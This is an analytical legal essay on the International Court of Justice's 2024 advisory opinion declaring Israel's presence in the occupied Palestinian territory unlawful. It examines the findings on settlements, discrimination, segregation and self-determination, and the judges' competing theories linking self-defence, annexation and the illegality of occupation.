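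David Kretzmer, an expert in international and constitutional law, holds a version of this view but still condemns Israel's rule. He writes that an occupation resulting from war is not illegal in itself, but that colonial and apartheid regimes always are. He argues that Israel's regime in the West Bank has become a colonial one or, if one prefers, an apartheid one. His evidence includes the fact that Palestinians received only 0.24 per cent of the "state land" allocated for private use.

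The objection is convincing as an account of the law of occupation. It weakens Lynk's tests and the claim by Ben-Naftali, Gross and Michaeli that the principles of occupation are enough to make the regime illegal. It weakens Ronen's argument much less, because an occupation can be a fact under the Hague Regulations and also violate the UN Charter. Similarly, possession of a car is a fact, and the traffic rules apply to whoever is driving, but the law of theft can still determine whether the driver may keep the car.

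A more troubling concern is that calling an occupation illegal could harm the people living under it. Commanders who hear that their presence is unlawful whatever they do may see less reason to follow the rules. Foreign courts might refuse to recognise anything the occupying power has done, including the certificates residents need to prove a birth or marriage. Some lawyers might also conclude that the law of occupation no longer applies, as Abi-Saab and Cohen did about occupations that have stopped being temporary.

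The Namibia opinion largely answers the legal part of this concern. The Court held that South Africa remained responsible for what it did in the territory, because responsibility depends on physical control, not on valid title. Other States had a duty not to recognise South Africa's rule, and its official acts there were invalid, but the Court made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, which foreign governments could not ignore without hurting the inhabitants. Lynk concludes from the opinion that a finding of illegality leaves the people's existing protections in force. The Nuremberg judgment supports the same conclusion, since German officers had the full duties of an occupier in territory that Germany had no right to hold.

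The effect on commanders is harder to judge. A finding that the whole presence is illegal removes one reward for good conduct, since the army can no longer become a lawful occupier by treating the residents well. But soldiers and officials can still be prosecuted for war crimes, and their government still owes compensation for the harm it causes. The Namibian case suggests that such a finding may not produce a quick withdrawal. South Africa agreed to leave only in 1988, seventeen years after the opinion, and until then Namibians still needed the rules that bind an occupying power.

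## What did the International Court of Justice decide in 2024?

In the Wall Opinion, the International Court of Justice did not say whether Israel's occupation as a whole was lawful. According to Longobardo (2025), this was because the General Assembly had not asked. The Assembly did ask on 30 December 2022, in paragraph 18 of resolution 77/247.

In the resolution, the Assembly asked two questions. The first was what legal consequences arise from Israel's "ongoing violation" of the Palestinian people's right to self-determination, from its "prolonged occupation, settlement and annexation" of the territory, and from related discriminatory laws and measures. The second was how these policies and practices "affect the legal status of the occupation", and what consequences that status has for all States and the United Nations.

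The request reached the Court on 19 January 2023. Fifty-seven governments and organisations filed written statements, and fifteen of them commented on the others' statements. Over six days in February 2024, the judges heard 49 UN member States, Palestine, the League of Arab States, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and the African Union. Israel did not speak at the hearings. The Court delivered its opinion on 19 July 2024.

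### Why the Court answered

Every participant that addressed the point accepted that the International Court of Justice had jurisdiction. The dispute was over whether the Court should use its discretion to decline to give an opinion, which it does only for "compelling reasons". The Court rejected the main objection, that Israel had not consented, because the question of Palestine was also a concern of the United Nations itself.

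Some participants also warned that an opinion would disrupt negotiations under the Oslo Accords. Others answered that the negotiations had been stalled for years, which made an opinion more necessary. In paragraph 40 the Court called the likely effect "a matter of conjecture" and declined to guess. This modest answer is reasonable, since judges have no good way to predict how governments will bargain. The Court gave a similar reply to the argument that an opinion would interfere with the Security Council's work, adding that the Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace and security.

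The complaint about biased wording had more substance. In its first question, the Assembly assumed that Israel had broken the law and asked only about the legal consequences. The Court replied in paragraph 49 that it would decide for itself whether each policy was lawful before considering consequences. This approach addressed the assumption, but the Assembly had still chosen the subject, asking about Israel's conduct without mentioning the threats Israel faces.

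### What the judges examined

The Secretary-General sent the Court a large dossier, mostly of UN material, and the judges assessed its reports by the standards they use in disputes between States. One standard is whether a source records an admission against the speaker's own interest. For example, one UN report cites the head of infrastructure at Israel's Civil Administration, who confirmed in July 2023 that the Administration rejected more than 90 per cent of Palestinian requests for building permits, a figure an Israeli official had little reason to exaggerate.

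In paragraph 77 the Court explained why it made no findings about individual incidents. The General Assembly wanted a legal assessment of policies, so the judges needed to establish only the main features of those policies. This is a sensible way to decide whether a permit system discriminates, because the rules and the rate of refusals matter more than any one family's application. It works less well when the facts are disputed. Israel had mostly addressed whether the Court should answer at all, so the judges had little from Israel to compare with the UN's account of Israeli policies.

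The Court also left out the war in Gaza. It noted in paragraph 81 that the Assembly had asked in December 2022 about "ongoing" policies, so the request did not cover Israel's conduct in Gaza in response to the attack by Hamas and other armed groups on 7 October 2023. Longobardo describes this as a cut-off at the date of the resolution, but the Court did use later evidence, including approvals of settlement homes up to October 2023. Those approvals continued a policy the Assembly had asked about, while the war began after the request. The opinion still covered Gaza as a territory. Paragraph 78 treats it as part of a single territorial unit with the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which mattered when the Court decided how far the illegality extended.

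The Court's reading of "legal status of the occupation" mattered even more. In paragraph 82, the Court took the Assembly to be asking in its second question how Israel's conduct affects whether it may lawfully remain in the territory at all. On a narrower reading, the answer would have been that settlements do not change the territory's status as occupied, because occupation depends on control. The rest of the question supports the Court's reading, since the Assembly also asked what consequences the status had for every State. That would be an odd thing to ask if the only possible answer was that the territory was still occupied.

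### Settlements

The International Court of Justice examined the whole settlement system, including the incentives, the roads and the law that applies to settlers. It did so because the French text of the resolution uses *colonisation*, which means the policy of building villages, whereas the English word "settlement" can mean either that policy or a village.

The Court began with Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which bans an occupying power from transferring its own civilians into occupied territory. It found nothing in the text or drafting history that limits the ban to forced transfers. This matters because settlers usually move to the West Bank by choice. An occupying power breaches the article if it organises or encourages the move, even if no local resident loses a home as a result.

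The Court found that Israel's land policies violated the Hague Regulations. Article 46 bans the confiscation of private property, and the Court allowed no exception, even for military needs (para. 122). Under Article 52, an occupying power may requisition property for its army. It must manage public land for the benefit of the local population or, exceptionally, for the army. Housing the occupying power's own civilians serves neither the army nor the local population.

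The Court reached a similar conclusion about natural resources. It cited UN reports that Palestinian farmland shrank from 2.4 million dunams in 1980 to about one million in 2010, and that agriculture's share of the territory's economy fell from 35 per cent in 1972 to less than 4 per cent by 2020. The fall in agriculture's share is the weaker evidence, because it happens in most economies as they develop. Development is a less likely explanation for the loss of more than half the farmland, especially as Israel restricted Palestinians' access to water.

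Article 49 also prohibits an occupying power from forcibly moving the local population, even within the territory. In paragraph 145 the Court held that a transfer can be forcible if residents have no choice but to leave, even when soldiers don't drive them out. An army may evacuate an area for imperative military reasons, but it must let the people return when the fighting there ends. The Court did not accept that Palestinians were being evacuated temporarily, because Israel often demolishes their buildings and then gives the land to settlements.

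The court also found that Israel's systematic failure to prevent or punish settler attacks on Palestinians, together with its own forces' excessive use of force, breached its duty to protect the residents' lives. UN reports described Israeli forces standing by during such attacks or even helping the settlers.

### Discriminatory laws and measures

To decide whether Israel discriminated against Palestinians, the Court first asked whether Israel treated them differently on grounds such as race, religion or ethnicity. It then asked whether Israel had a reasonable and objective justification that served a legitimate public aim, in which case the different treatment would not be discrimination. The Court considered only systemic measures in the occupied territory that were linked to the policies in the Assembly's question, so it did not assess discrimination inside Israel.

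The Court applied this test to residence permits in East Jerusalem, restrictions on movement and the demolition of buildings. Under the permit rules, if one spouse lives in East Jerusalem and the other is a Palestinian from the West Bank, the couple may have to live apart, move away and risk losing the East Jerusalem spouse's residence rights, or apply for an annual permit for the other spouse. Settlers do not face this choice. The Court held that the residence permit policy had no legitimate aim because it resulted from and advanced the annexation of the city.

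In early 2023 the UN counted 565 obstacles to movement in the West Bank, including 49 checkpoints with permanent staff. Security is a more serious justification here than it is for residence permits, since checkpoints can stop attackers. In paragraph 205, the Court found that Israel could not rely on the safety of settlements it had no right to build, and that restricting all Palestinians solely because they are Palestinian was disproportionate to any legitimate aim. The second finding is more important for ordinary security measures. It could still allow a checkpoint where people are stopped because of evidence about them, but not one where a whole population is treated as suspect.

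Israel demolishes buildings as a punishment or because the owner had no permit. Punitive demolitions usually target the home of someone accused of a terrorist offence, where relatives often live too. Israeli courts trace the practice to a British emergency regulation of 1945. The Court said it punishes people for acts they did not commit, which Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids. The Court also found it discriminatory, because Israel appears never to have used it against Israeli civilians who committed similar offences.

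Demolitions for lack of a permit affect many more people. According to a UN fact-finding mission, Israel had refused 94 per cent of Palestinian applications in the twenty years before 2013. Many families therefore build without permission. Settlers also build without permits, but Israel often legalises their buildings afterwards. This makes the finding of discrimination convincing, because a government that only wanted its planning laws obeyed would have enforced them against both groups.

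### Segregation and apartheid

The most disputed finding concerns Article 3 of the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, a treaty that binds Israel. Article 3 requires States to prevent, prohibit and eradicate "racial segregation and apartheid" in territories under their jurisdiction. Several participants argued that Israel's policies amounted to segregation, apartheid or both.

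The International Court of Justice found that Palestinians and settlers were separated both physically and legally. Palestinians live in enclaves cut off from one another and from the settlements, and they are subject to different courts and laws from settlers. In paragraph 229, the Court called this a "near-complete separation" and held that Israel's legislation and measures breached Article 3. It did not define segregation or apartheid, or say which of them it had found.

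The judges disagreed about whether the Court had made a finding of apartheid. Judge Tladi wrote that it was impossible not to see the similarity between Israel's practices and those of apartheid South Africa. *Inherent Illegality* (2025), a case note in a Cambridge law journal, places President Salam on Tladi's side and Judge Iwasawa on the other, while Judge Nolte thought the Court had left the question open. The note calls a finding of apartheid a plausible reading of the opinion, perhaps even the most compelling one, but suggests that the ambiguity was a compromise, since the Court was clear about most other issues.

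Nolte's reading is the safest. The facts the Court listed amount to segregation in the ordinary sense, and either segregation or apartheid is enough to breach Article 3. Treaties that make apartheid a crime define it by a purpose of racial domination or an intention to maintain a regime of domination, and the Court made no finding of either. A government citing the opinion can therefore say that Israel breached the article on segregation and apartheid, but it goes beyond the text if it says that the Court found Israel guilty of apartheid.

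### Self-determination

The Court recognised the Palestinian people's right to self-determination in 2004. In 2024 it added, in paragraph 233, that the right is a peremptory norm in cases of foreign occupation such as this one. It had previously described respect for the right as an obligation that States owe to the whole international community. Such an obligation gives every State an interest in protecting the right but is not necessarily peremptory.

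The judges divided the right into four elements and found that Israel had violated each of them:

- A people has a right to the integrity of its territory. Israel had broken up the West Bank with settlements and roads and had annexed large parts of the territory.
- A people is protected against measures that disperse it. Israel's policies had pushed Palestinians out of some areas, and its limits on travel had separated those in Gaza from those in the West Bank and East Jerusalem.
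- A people has permanent sovereignty over its natural resources, which Israel had exploited for its own benefit.
- A people may freely decide its political status and pursue its development. Israel had obstructed this through its restrictions and through the territory's dependence on it for basic goods and services.

One participant argued that self-determination is relative and should not change existing borders. On this view, the Court should have assessed whether the Palestinians' exercise of the right had infringed Israel's territorial integrity or security. The Court did not do so. It held in paragraph 237 that the right includes an independent and sovereign State over the whole of the occupied territory, and that Israel must not impede that right. The objection about borders was weak because that territory lies outside Israel, but the objection about security was stronger and divided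 the judges.

In paragraph 243, the Court found that Israel had aggravated its violation of the Palestinian people's right to self-determination by pursuing its unlawful policies for decades. The longer an occupation lasts, the longer a people is kept from deciding its political future. Someone born in Ramallah in 1968 had lived under occupation for 56 years by the time of the opinion.

### From unlawful policies to unlawful presence

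In answering the Assembly's second question, the Court held in paragraph 251 that whether Israel may be in the territory depends on *jus ad bellum* and the right to self-determination, not on the rules governing an occupying power's conduct.

Before this, the Court had cited several UN resolutions as expressing views similar to its own, but they support its view less than the Court suggests. The Security Council's 1968 resolution on Jerusalem, for example, concerned the status of the land rather than the legality of the Israeli army's presence. It is good evidence that Israel's claims to Jerusalem were invalid, but it leaves open whether Israel had to withdraw.

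The Court began its argument in paragraph 252 by recalling that Israel had extended its sovereignty and laws to parts of the territory and moved its citizens there. It concluded that these changes showed an intention to create a permanent and irreversible presence.

In paragraph 253 the International Court of Justice explained why this intention matters under the law on the use of force. An occupation is by its nature a continued use of force in foreign territory, so the ban on acquiring land by force applies for as long as it lasts, and occupation "can under no circumstances serve as the source of title to territory". An army that entered lawfully is still using force thirty years later, and its government breaks the ban if it starts to use that force to keep the land. In paragraph 254 the Court stated that Israel has violated the ban and that this has "a direct impact" on the legality of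 its presence.

The Court also reasoned from self-determination. In paragraph 257 it held that an occupying power may not use occupation to keep the population indefinitely in "suspension and uncertainty", unable to decide its own future, while the occupying power absorbs some of its land. It added that the occupying power may not attach conditions to the existence of that right. This is the closest the opinion comes to a rule against control without an end date.

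The Court's wording suggests that its reasoning does not make every occupation unlawful, even though every occupation stops a people from governing itself for a time. Longobardo complains that the Court did not settle this point, but it refers to a "prolonged deprivation" and to people left in suspension "indefinitely". *Inherent Illegality* similarly distinguishes temporary interference with self-determination from interference that is designed or likely to prevent its exercise permanently. For example, an army that occupies a province for two years while it negotiates its withdrawal delays self-determination, but a government that settles the province with its own citizens takes away part of what the people would have decided about.

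Some participants compared Israel's position with South Africa's in Namibia. The Court recorded the comparison in paragraph 260 but did not adopt it as a reason for finding Israel's presence illegal. It later cited the Namibia opinion on the consequences of illegality. The caution is understandable, since South Africa's mandate over Namibia had been revoked and Israel never held a mandate.

The Court's central holding, in paragraph 261, is that Israel's "sustained abuse" of its position as an occupying power "violates fundamental principles of international law" and makes its presence in the territory unlawful. The abuse consists of annexation, an assertion of permanent control, and the continued frustration of the Palestinian people's right to self-determination.

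The Court did not say whether any one of these would have been enough. In paragraph 284, it says that its answers rest on all its legal grounds together, each read in light of the others. This makes the holding hard to apply to a government that stays indefinitely but annexes nothing and builds no settlements. In the passage on "suspension and uncertainty", the Court seems to condemn that kind of control too, but the same sentence also mentions the integration of territory. A future court could rely on the passage to condemn indefinite control alone, but it would be going further than the Court did in this opinion.

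### When the presence became unlawful, and where

The Court did not decide whether Israel had acted in lawful self-defence in 1967. Longobardo agrees that the occupation is unlawful but thinks the analysis should have started with that question. If the war was unlawful, the occupation was unlawful from its first day. If it was lawful self-defence, the occupation became unlawful later, and the Court should have said when. He finds the opinion inconsistent on this point because the Court says Israel's policies "render" its presence unlawful, which implies a change, yet requires Israel to return property taken since 1967.

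The missing date is a real gap, but the opinion is less inconsistent than he suggests. The Court states in paragraph 267 that Israel's violations made its presence illegal, which fits a presence that was lawful at first and became unlawful later. The duty to return property taken from 1967 onwards does not imply that the whole occupation was unlawful then, because confiscating private land breached the Hague Regulations even in the first week. The Court also did not need to decide whether Israel had fought the war lawfully, since even a State that fought in self-defence may not keep the land it captured. It remains unclear from the opinion whether the army's presence was still lawful in 1975 or 1995.

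The Court was clearer about where the illegality applies. Paragraph 262 extends it to all the Palestinian territory that Israel occupied in 1967, although the Court had found annexation only in large parts of it. The Court reasoned that this territory is a single unit, which Israel had fragmented, and that the Palestinian people has a right to self-determination over all of it. This reasoning supports the finding on self-determination better than the finding on annexation. A settlement near Hebron reduces the territory in which people from Hebron and Gaza City could form a State, but it does not show that Israel wants to acquire land in Gaza City.

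Three participants argued that the Oslo Accords allow Israel to stay for its security. The Court answered in paragraph 263 that the accords do not permit Israel to annex land or maintain a permanent presence for security purposes, which does not quite settle whether they permit a temporary presence. The Court also confirmed in paragraph 264 that Israel keeps all its duties towards the residents until it leaves.

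### The votes

The fifteen judges voted separately on the nine clauses in paragraph 285. They disagreed less than the 11–4 vote on unlawful presence suggests. Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu opposed that clause but voted for the one that obliges Israel to evacuate all its settlers. These votes are consistent, since transferring settlers breaches the Fourth Geneva Convention even if the army may stay. Tomka's votes seem harder to reconcile, because he also supported three clauses about other States and the United Nations that describe Israel's presence as unlawful. Vice-President Sebutinde voted against every clause except the one on jurisdiction.

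| Clause | What the Court decided | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has jurisdiction to give the opinion | 15–0 | None |
| 2 | It will answer the request | 14–1 | Sebutinde |
| 3 | Israel's continued presence in the territory is unlawful | 11–4 | Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham, Aurescu |
| 4 | Israel must end that presence as rapidly as possible | 11–4 | Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham, Aurescu |
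| 5 | Israel must immediately stop new settlement activity and evacuate all settlers | 14–1 | Sebutinde |
| 6 | Israel must make reparation for the damage it has caused | 14–1 | Sebutinde |
| 7 | All States must refuse to recognise the situation as legal or help maintain it | 12–3 | Sebutinde, Abraham, Aurescu |
| 8 | International organisations, including the United Nations, must refuse to recognise it as legal | 12–3 | Sebutinde, Abraham, Aurescu |
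| 9 | The United Nations should consider how to end the unlawful presence as rapidly as possible | 12–3 | Sebutinde, Abraham, Aurescu |

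## Why did unlawful conduct make the occupation itself unlawful?

A State that breaks a rule must ordinarily stop the breach and repair the damage. An occupying power that has moved its own citizens into the territory must bring them home, cancel the measures that supported the move and compensate the people it harmed, but it does not have to withdraw its army. Judges on both sides of the 2024 vote accepted this. Nolte and Cleveland (2024), who voted with the majority, wrote in *Joint Declaration of Judges Nolte and Cleveland* that a settlement policy contrary to the Fourth Geneva Convention would not by itself oblige an occupying power to end the occupation.

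Fourteen of the fifteen judges also agreed that Israel was annexing at least part of the territory and violating the Palestinian people's right to self-determination. Eleven of them concluded that Israel had to leave, while the other three concluded that it only had to stop annexing land.

### The missing link

Tomka and colleagues followed the Court's reasoning as far as the finding that Israel was violating the ban on acquiring territory by force. At that point, they wrote, the reasoning "abruptly takes an entirely different turn", moving from the illegality of Israel's conduct in the territory to the illegality of its presence there. They saw no argument connecting the two and called this a "missing link".

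In the three judges' view, an occupying power that annexes land must cancel the annexation and all its effects, and it remains bound by the law of occupation. Israel would have to repeal its laws on East Jerusalem, stop applying Israeli law in the settlements and remove the settlers, but its soldiers could stay. The judges reasoned similarly that because every occupation hinders self-determination, the hindrance alone cannot make an occupation unlawful. They held that the annexation and the practices that go with it do violate that right.

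They accepted that a lawful occupation can become unlawful, though not through the passage of time alone, but they did not explain what would make it unlawful. They asked instead whether Israel could withdraw without exposing itself to serious threats, and did not connect that question to the legal conditions of self-defence.

Jasmine Moussa, who appeared for Egypt in the case, answers the objection in Verfassungsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Israel's Policies and Practices* (2024). She argues that one policy can break two bodies of law. A settlement breaches the Fourth Geneva Convention and is also evidence of annexation, which the law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*) prohibits. On this account, the Court applied *jus ad bellum* directly to the same facts rather than turning a breach of *jus in bello* into a breach of *jus ad bellum*.

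Moussa is right that annexation falls under the law on the use of force. The three judges treated it as a breach of an occupying power's duties, even though they had accepted that Israel violated the ban on acquiring territory by force. But her answer does not fully explain why annexation makes the occupation itself unlawful. A State can use its army both to stop attacks and to hold land for its settlers. The ban on conquest makes it unlawful to hold the land for settlers, but does not by itself mean that the army may no longer stop attacks.

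### An opinion without self-defence

Charlesworth (2024), in *Declaration of Judge Charlesworth*, concluded by elimination that self-defence was the only justification Israel's presence could have. An occupation rests on the use or threat of armed force, so it needs a basis in the law on the use of force for as long as it lasts. The Security Council never authorised Israel to hold the territory by force. The Oslo Accords divided powers between Israel and the Palestinian institutions without changing either side's claims about the occupation. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a State to defend itself when an armed attack occurs, provided that its response is necessary and proportionate.

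The term self-defence does not appear in the 2024 Opinion. In the 2004 Wall Opinion, the Court had at least given reasons for setting self-defence aside, holding that Article 51 had "no relevance" because Israel did not attribute the attacks to a foreign State and because the threat came from territory that Israel controlled. In 2024 it held only that Israel's security concerns could not override the ban on acquiring territory by force.

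In *The Notion of an Illegal Occupation in the ICJ's Palestine Advisory Opinion*, Milanovic (2025), a professor of international law at the University of Reading, thinks the silence resulted from a compromise among the judges. He supports the Court's conclusion but finds its reasoning "somewhat opaque and undeveloped". None of the eleven judges in the majority believed that self-defence could justify the occupation, but they disagreed about why. He reconstructs five explanations from their separate opinions.

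The omission looks odd beside the war in Ukraine, where the lawfulness of each side's occupation depends on self-defence. Russia has occupied parts of Ukraine since 2014 without any valid claim to self-defence, so its occupation has been unlawful from the first day, and would have been even without any annexation. Holding Crimea for another fifty years would not make the occupation lawful. Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it until March 2025. Milanovic argues that this occupation was lawful because a State under attack may carry the fight into the attacker's territory if doing so helps to repel the attack.

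Ukraine's right to stay in Kursk depended on Russia's attack continuing. If Russia had stopped fighting, withdrawn and given up its claims, Ukraine would soon have had to leave too. Yoram Dinstein, by contrast, holds that a State has to meet the conditions for self-defence when it begins to use force but not throughout the war. Most lawyers now think the conditions apply for as long as the force continues, and the Court seems to have agreed when it described occupation as a continued use of force.

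### Unlawful from 1967

The simplest explanation would be that Israel never had a right to be in the territory. Nawaf Salam, then the Court's president, came closest to saying so. He accepted that nobody had asked the Court about the events of 1967, but recalled that the General Assembly had condemned the occupation as illegal from the outset, and thought this could only reinforce the Court's conclusion. Vice-President Sebutinde believed instead that Israel took the territory in self-defence and that later events could not make a lawful occupation unlawful.

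If the occupation had been unlawful from the start, Israel would have had to leave in June 1967 whatever it did afterwards, so there would be no need to explain how its later conduct made the occupation unlawful. The occupation's duration would not matter either, except that the wrong would have gone on for longer.

The 2024 Opinion does not fit well with the view that the occupation was unlawful from the start, because the Court wrote that Israel's abuse "renders" its presence unlawful, which implies a change. Tomka and colleagues also point out that deciding who was responsible for the Six-Day War would have required a complete record and argument from both sides, and the Court had neither. The General Assembly's second question would have had little point, since settlements could not affect the legality of an occupation that was unlawful before anyone built them.

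### Self-defence as irrelevant

*Declaration of Judge Tladi* took the firmest line on security, holding that Israel's security concerns cannot override its obligations under international law and count only where a specific legal rule takes them into account. Self-defence is such a rule, but Tladi found several obstacles to it, each insurmountable in his view. He required an armed attack by a State, as well as necessity and proportionality, and he relied on the Wall Opinion's ruling about threats from inside occupied territory. On this reading, the relevant *jus ad bellum* rule is the ban on annexation.

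It is hard to know how many judges agreed. Judges Bhandari, Brant, Gómez Robledo, Iwasawa and Xue also voted with the majority, and none of them wrote about self-defence. Milanovic thinks some of them may have considered it irrelevant, because otherwise they could have been expected to mention it, but he is cautious about drawing conclusions from their silence.

Two of Tladi's obstacles are contested. States and scholars have long disagreed about whether an armed group can carry out an "armed attack" without a State behind it, and about whether the Wall Opinion rules out self-defence against attacks from occupied territory. Tladi also concentrated on whether self-defence could justify Israel's policies, such as annexation and discrimination, which it plainly could not. The harder question is whether it could justify the troops' presence.

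A more serious difficulty is that if the ban on annexation decides the matter, Israel could comply by giving up its claim to the land, and the three dissenting judges' objection would again apply in full. Duration has no independent role on this reading, because annexation is as unlawful in the first week of an occupation as in its fiftieth year.

### An occupation that is no longer necessary

Judges Yusuf and Charlesworth took self-defence seriously and concluded that Israel did not meet its conditions.

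Yusuf had a separate argument based on the law of occupation, but he also held that an occupying power must be able to show "at all times" that its presence is necessary and proportionate, and that it may not rely on a threat that might one day emerge from the territory. He concluded that force used against an occupied population for more than half a century goes beyond any defensive need that might once have justified it. He also suspected that Israel's breaches of the law of occupation were helping to keep the conflict going, which in turn gave a reason to prolong the occupation. His argument rests mainly on duration, and he says little about the attacks Israel has actually faced.

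Charlesworth assumed for the sake of argument that Israel was the victim of an armed attack, and that nothing barred it outright from occupying the territory in response. Even so, she argued that only an armed attack justifies force, not the broader category of security threats. In her view, armed resistance by residents does not in itself justify continuing an occupation, and Israel cannot rely on the need to protect settlements that it had no right to build.

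She then asked whether the occupation served the purpose of self-defence, which is to halt or repel an attack and restore the situation that existed before it. She considered three aspects:

- **The character of the control.** Self-defence protects a State's own territory, whereas a State that annexes land is expanding at someone else's expense. Necessity and proportionality also call for temporary measures, which the State keeps under review as the attack changes. A government that annexes land in response to an attack is in effect assuming that the attack will never end.
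- **Its territorial extent.** Self-defence may justify operations in the area an attack comes from, but Israel controls the entire territory in which the Palestinian people exercises its right to self-determination.
- **Its length.** Israel had held the territory for more than 57 years.

Charlesworth accepted that international law sets no time limit on self-defence. But she argued that "the longer time passes, the less plausible" it becomes that an armed attack is still occurring, and that a State needs to occupy a whole foreign territory to repel it. A government whose army occupies a valley the week after rockets from there hit its towns has little to explain. If the army is still there twenty years later, the government has to explain why, in all that time, border defences, limited raids or an agreement with its neighbours would not have been enough. Charlesworth's reasoning gives Lynk's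 second test a basis in the law on the use of force, which it had lacked.

This argument links Israel's conduct to its presence. It treats the annexation as evidence that Israel's troops are doing more than self-defence allows, rather than as a separate offence for which Israel forfeits the right to keep them in the territory. If the occupation as a whole goes beyond what self-defence allows, Israel has to end all of it.

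The argument has weaknesses. Charlesworth did not separate necessity from proportionality, and it is unclear whether she would weigh the harm to Palestinians against the harm to Israelis that the occupation prevents. She did not decide whether attacks by Hamas inside Israel count as armed attacks. She also regretted that the Court had not received adequate information about the threats to Israel, which makes it harder to be confident about what is necessary to meet them. The argument from time is less convincing against an enemy that keeps attacking, since thirty years of repeated attacks give no reason to expect the next year to be free of them. Her points about annexation and territorial extent would still hold, because even unending attacks from one town do not make it necessary for a State to build houses for its own citizens outside another.

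Nolte and Cleveland would allow a State that has defended itself a reasonable period after the main fighting ends to find out which threats remain, negotiate in good faith for security guarantees and organise an orderly withdrawal. Without such a period, an army might have to leave the day after a ceasefire and fight its way back a month later. They did not say how long the period should be, but a government could normally complete these tasks in far less than 57 years.

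### Self-defence as a pretext

Tladi also argued from the facts that Israel's violations were so serious, and had continued for so long despite repeated calls to stop them, that they revealed the true purpose of its presence. He concluded that Israel had used occupation "as a front", and that the enterprise "is simply annexation". On this view, Israel has no self-defence claim to lose, because it is not really acting in self-defence.

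Duration matters here as evidence of purpose. A government that keeps building settlements through decades of UN resolutions is acting deliberately, not by mistake. Salam's declaration, published in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the legal consequences* (2024), recounts legal advice that Israel's government received in September 1967. Theodor Meron, then the legal adviser to the foreign ministry, told the prime minister's office that civilian settlements in the West Bank would violate the Fourth Geneva Convention. He also warned that settlements in the Etzion Bloc, south of Jerusalem, would be seen as evidence of an intention to annex the area.

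Meron's memorandum proves that the government knew the law three months after the war, but not that the security justification was a sham. Milanovic objects that Tladi assumes a single purpose, when Israel has probably had several. An army officer may want only to prevent attacks, while a minister wants to keep the land permanently, and the balance between such people has changed over the years. Calling a claim of self-defence a pretext also normally requires some analysis of the facts. Russia's claim against Ukraine is a pretext partly because Ukraine had not attacked Russia and was not about to. Attacks on Israel are real, so Tladi would have needed to show why they did not justify any part of the occupation.

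### A valid claim lost through abuse

Nolte and Cleveland accepted that Israel has legitimate security concerns, has suffered numerous attacks from the territory, and might have acted in self-defence in 1967. They held, however, that an occupying army's presence needs "a credible link to a defensive and temporary purpose". An army that mistreats detainees or fails to supply hospitals breaks the law without losing that link. But once the army's presence becomes "a vehicle for achieving annexation", the State loses any justification for being there, including self-defence.

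This is the most direct answer to the missing-link objection. Most violations need only be reversed, as the objection holds, but annexation is different because it is the one result that self-defence can never justify, and an occupying army is itself the means of achieving it.

The two judges also concluded that Israel meant to keep the whole West Bank, a wider intention to annex than some of their colleagues saw. They cited a 2021 Israeli military map that showed Israel and the West Bank as a single territory, and a map Netanyahu held up at the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that showed Israel covering all the Palestinian territory. They also noted that settlements had spread deep into Area C and, more recently, into Area B. Their conclusion did not settle the position in Gaza, and *Separate opinion of Judge Cleveland* states that the Court had not substantiated its finding on Gaza.

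Length of time plays only a small part in this reasoning. A State could abuse an occupation in its second month, while one that stayed for twenty years and negotiated honestly might not have abused it. A long occupation mainly gives a government more opportunity to turn a defensive presence into a permanent one.

Nolte and Cleveland did not say how much annexation it takes to invalidate an otherwise valid claim of self-defence, though their reference to the "comprehensive nature" of Israel's effort suggests that annexing one hilltop would not be enough. Lawyers also disagree about what kind of argument this is. Verfassungsblog's article presents it as a finding that an occupation used for annexation cannot be necessary or proportionate, which would make it close to Charlesworth's view. Milanovic reads it as a separate idea, that a State can meet every condition of self-defence and still lose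 its claim because of its main aim.

### The predominant-purpose test

To make that idea more definite, Milanovic borrows from the European Court of Human Rights. Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits governments from restricting rights for any purpose the Convention does not allow. In the leading case, *Merabishvili v Georgia* (2017), the authorities had arrested an opposition leader and former prime minister on criminal charges and held him before trial. The judges found his arrest and detention mostly lawful, but decided that at one point the authorities had begun to use the detention chiefly to make him disclose information.

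The European Court of Human Rights has held that when a government acts for both a proper and an improper purpose, the improper one does not automatically create a violation. The judges saw a considerable difference between detaining a suspect for good reasons while being pleased that he is a political rival, and using the charges as a cover. They asked which purpose was predominant, the one that "truly actuated" the authorities. The answer depends on all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the improper purpose is, and the predominant purpose can change while the measure continues. A year later the court applied this test to Russia's repeated arrests of the opposition politician Aleksey Navalnyy and found that an aim which might have looked legitimate at first had become less plausible with each arrest.

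Under this test, Israel's occupation would become unlawful once annexation, or the denial of self-determination, was the main reason for it. This would be true even if a court assumed that Israel took the territory lawfully and still faces armed attacks to which the occupation is a necessary and proportionate response. The change could happen gradually, and at different times in different areas. Duration would matter because it gives a State's purposes time to change and leaves a record from which judges can tell whether they have. The record would have to identify the officials who decide the State's policies, since their intentions count as the State's.

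Djanaralieva applies a similar idea, misuse of power, to particular measures under *jus in bello*, while Milanovic applies it under *jus ad bellum* to the army's entire presence.

The main difficulty would be deciding which purpose predominates. One test is what the government would do if one of its purposes disappeared. If the army would stay even after the attacks stopped for good, defence is probably not the main reason for its presence. Defence probably is the main reason if the government would keep the same troops in the same places after giving up every claim to the land. Given Israel's record since 1967, the first outcome is easier to imagine in the West Bank, particularly around the settlements. But this test requires a prediction, and governments rarely provide honest evidence of what they would do.

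### The obstacle in the Nicaragua judgment

The International Court of Justice has rejected an argument of this kind before. In the 1980s the United States supported armed rebels against Nicaragua's government, and said it was defending El Salvador against rebels whom Nicaragua was supplying. Nicaragua replied that this was a pretext for imposing American will on the country. In 1986 the Court held that an additional motive, "one perhaps even more decisive", would not prevent the United States from relying on collective self-defence if the conditions for it were met. The Court rejected the American claim because those conditions were not met.

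The judgment seems to rule the test out, because a motive more decisive than self-defence is a predominant purpose. The Court's earlier approach has good reasons behind it, since judges can establish whether an attack took place more reliably than what a president wanted. Milanovic gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States and Britain justified by older Security Council resolutions. A court would do better to interpret those resolutions than to investigate the purposes of George W. Bush and Tony Blair.

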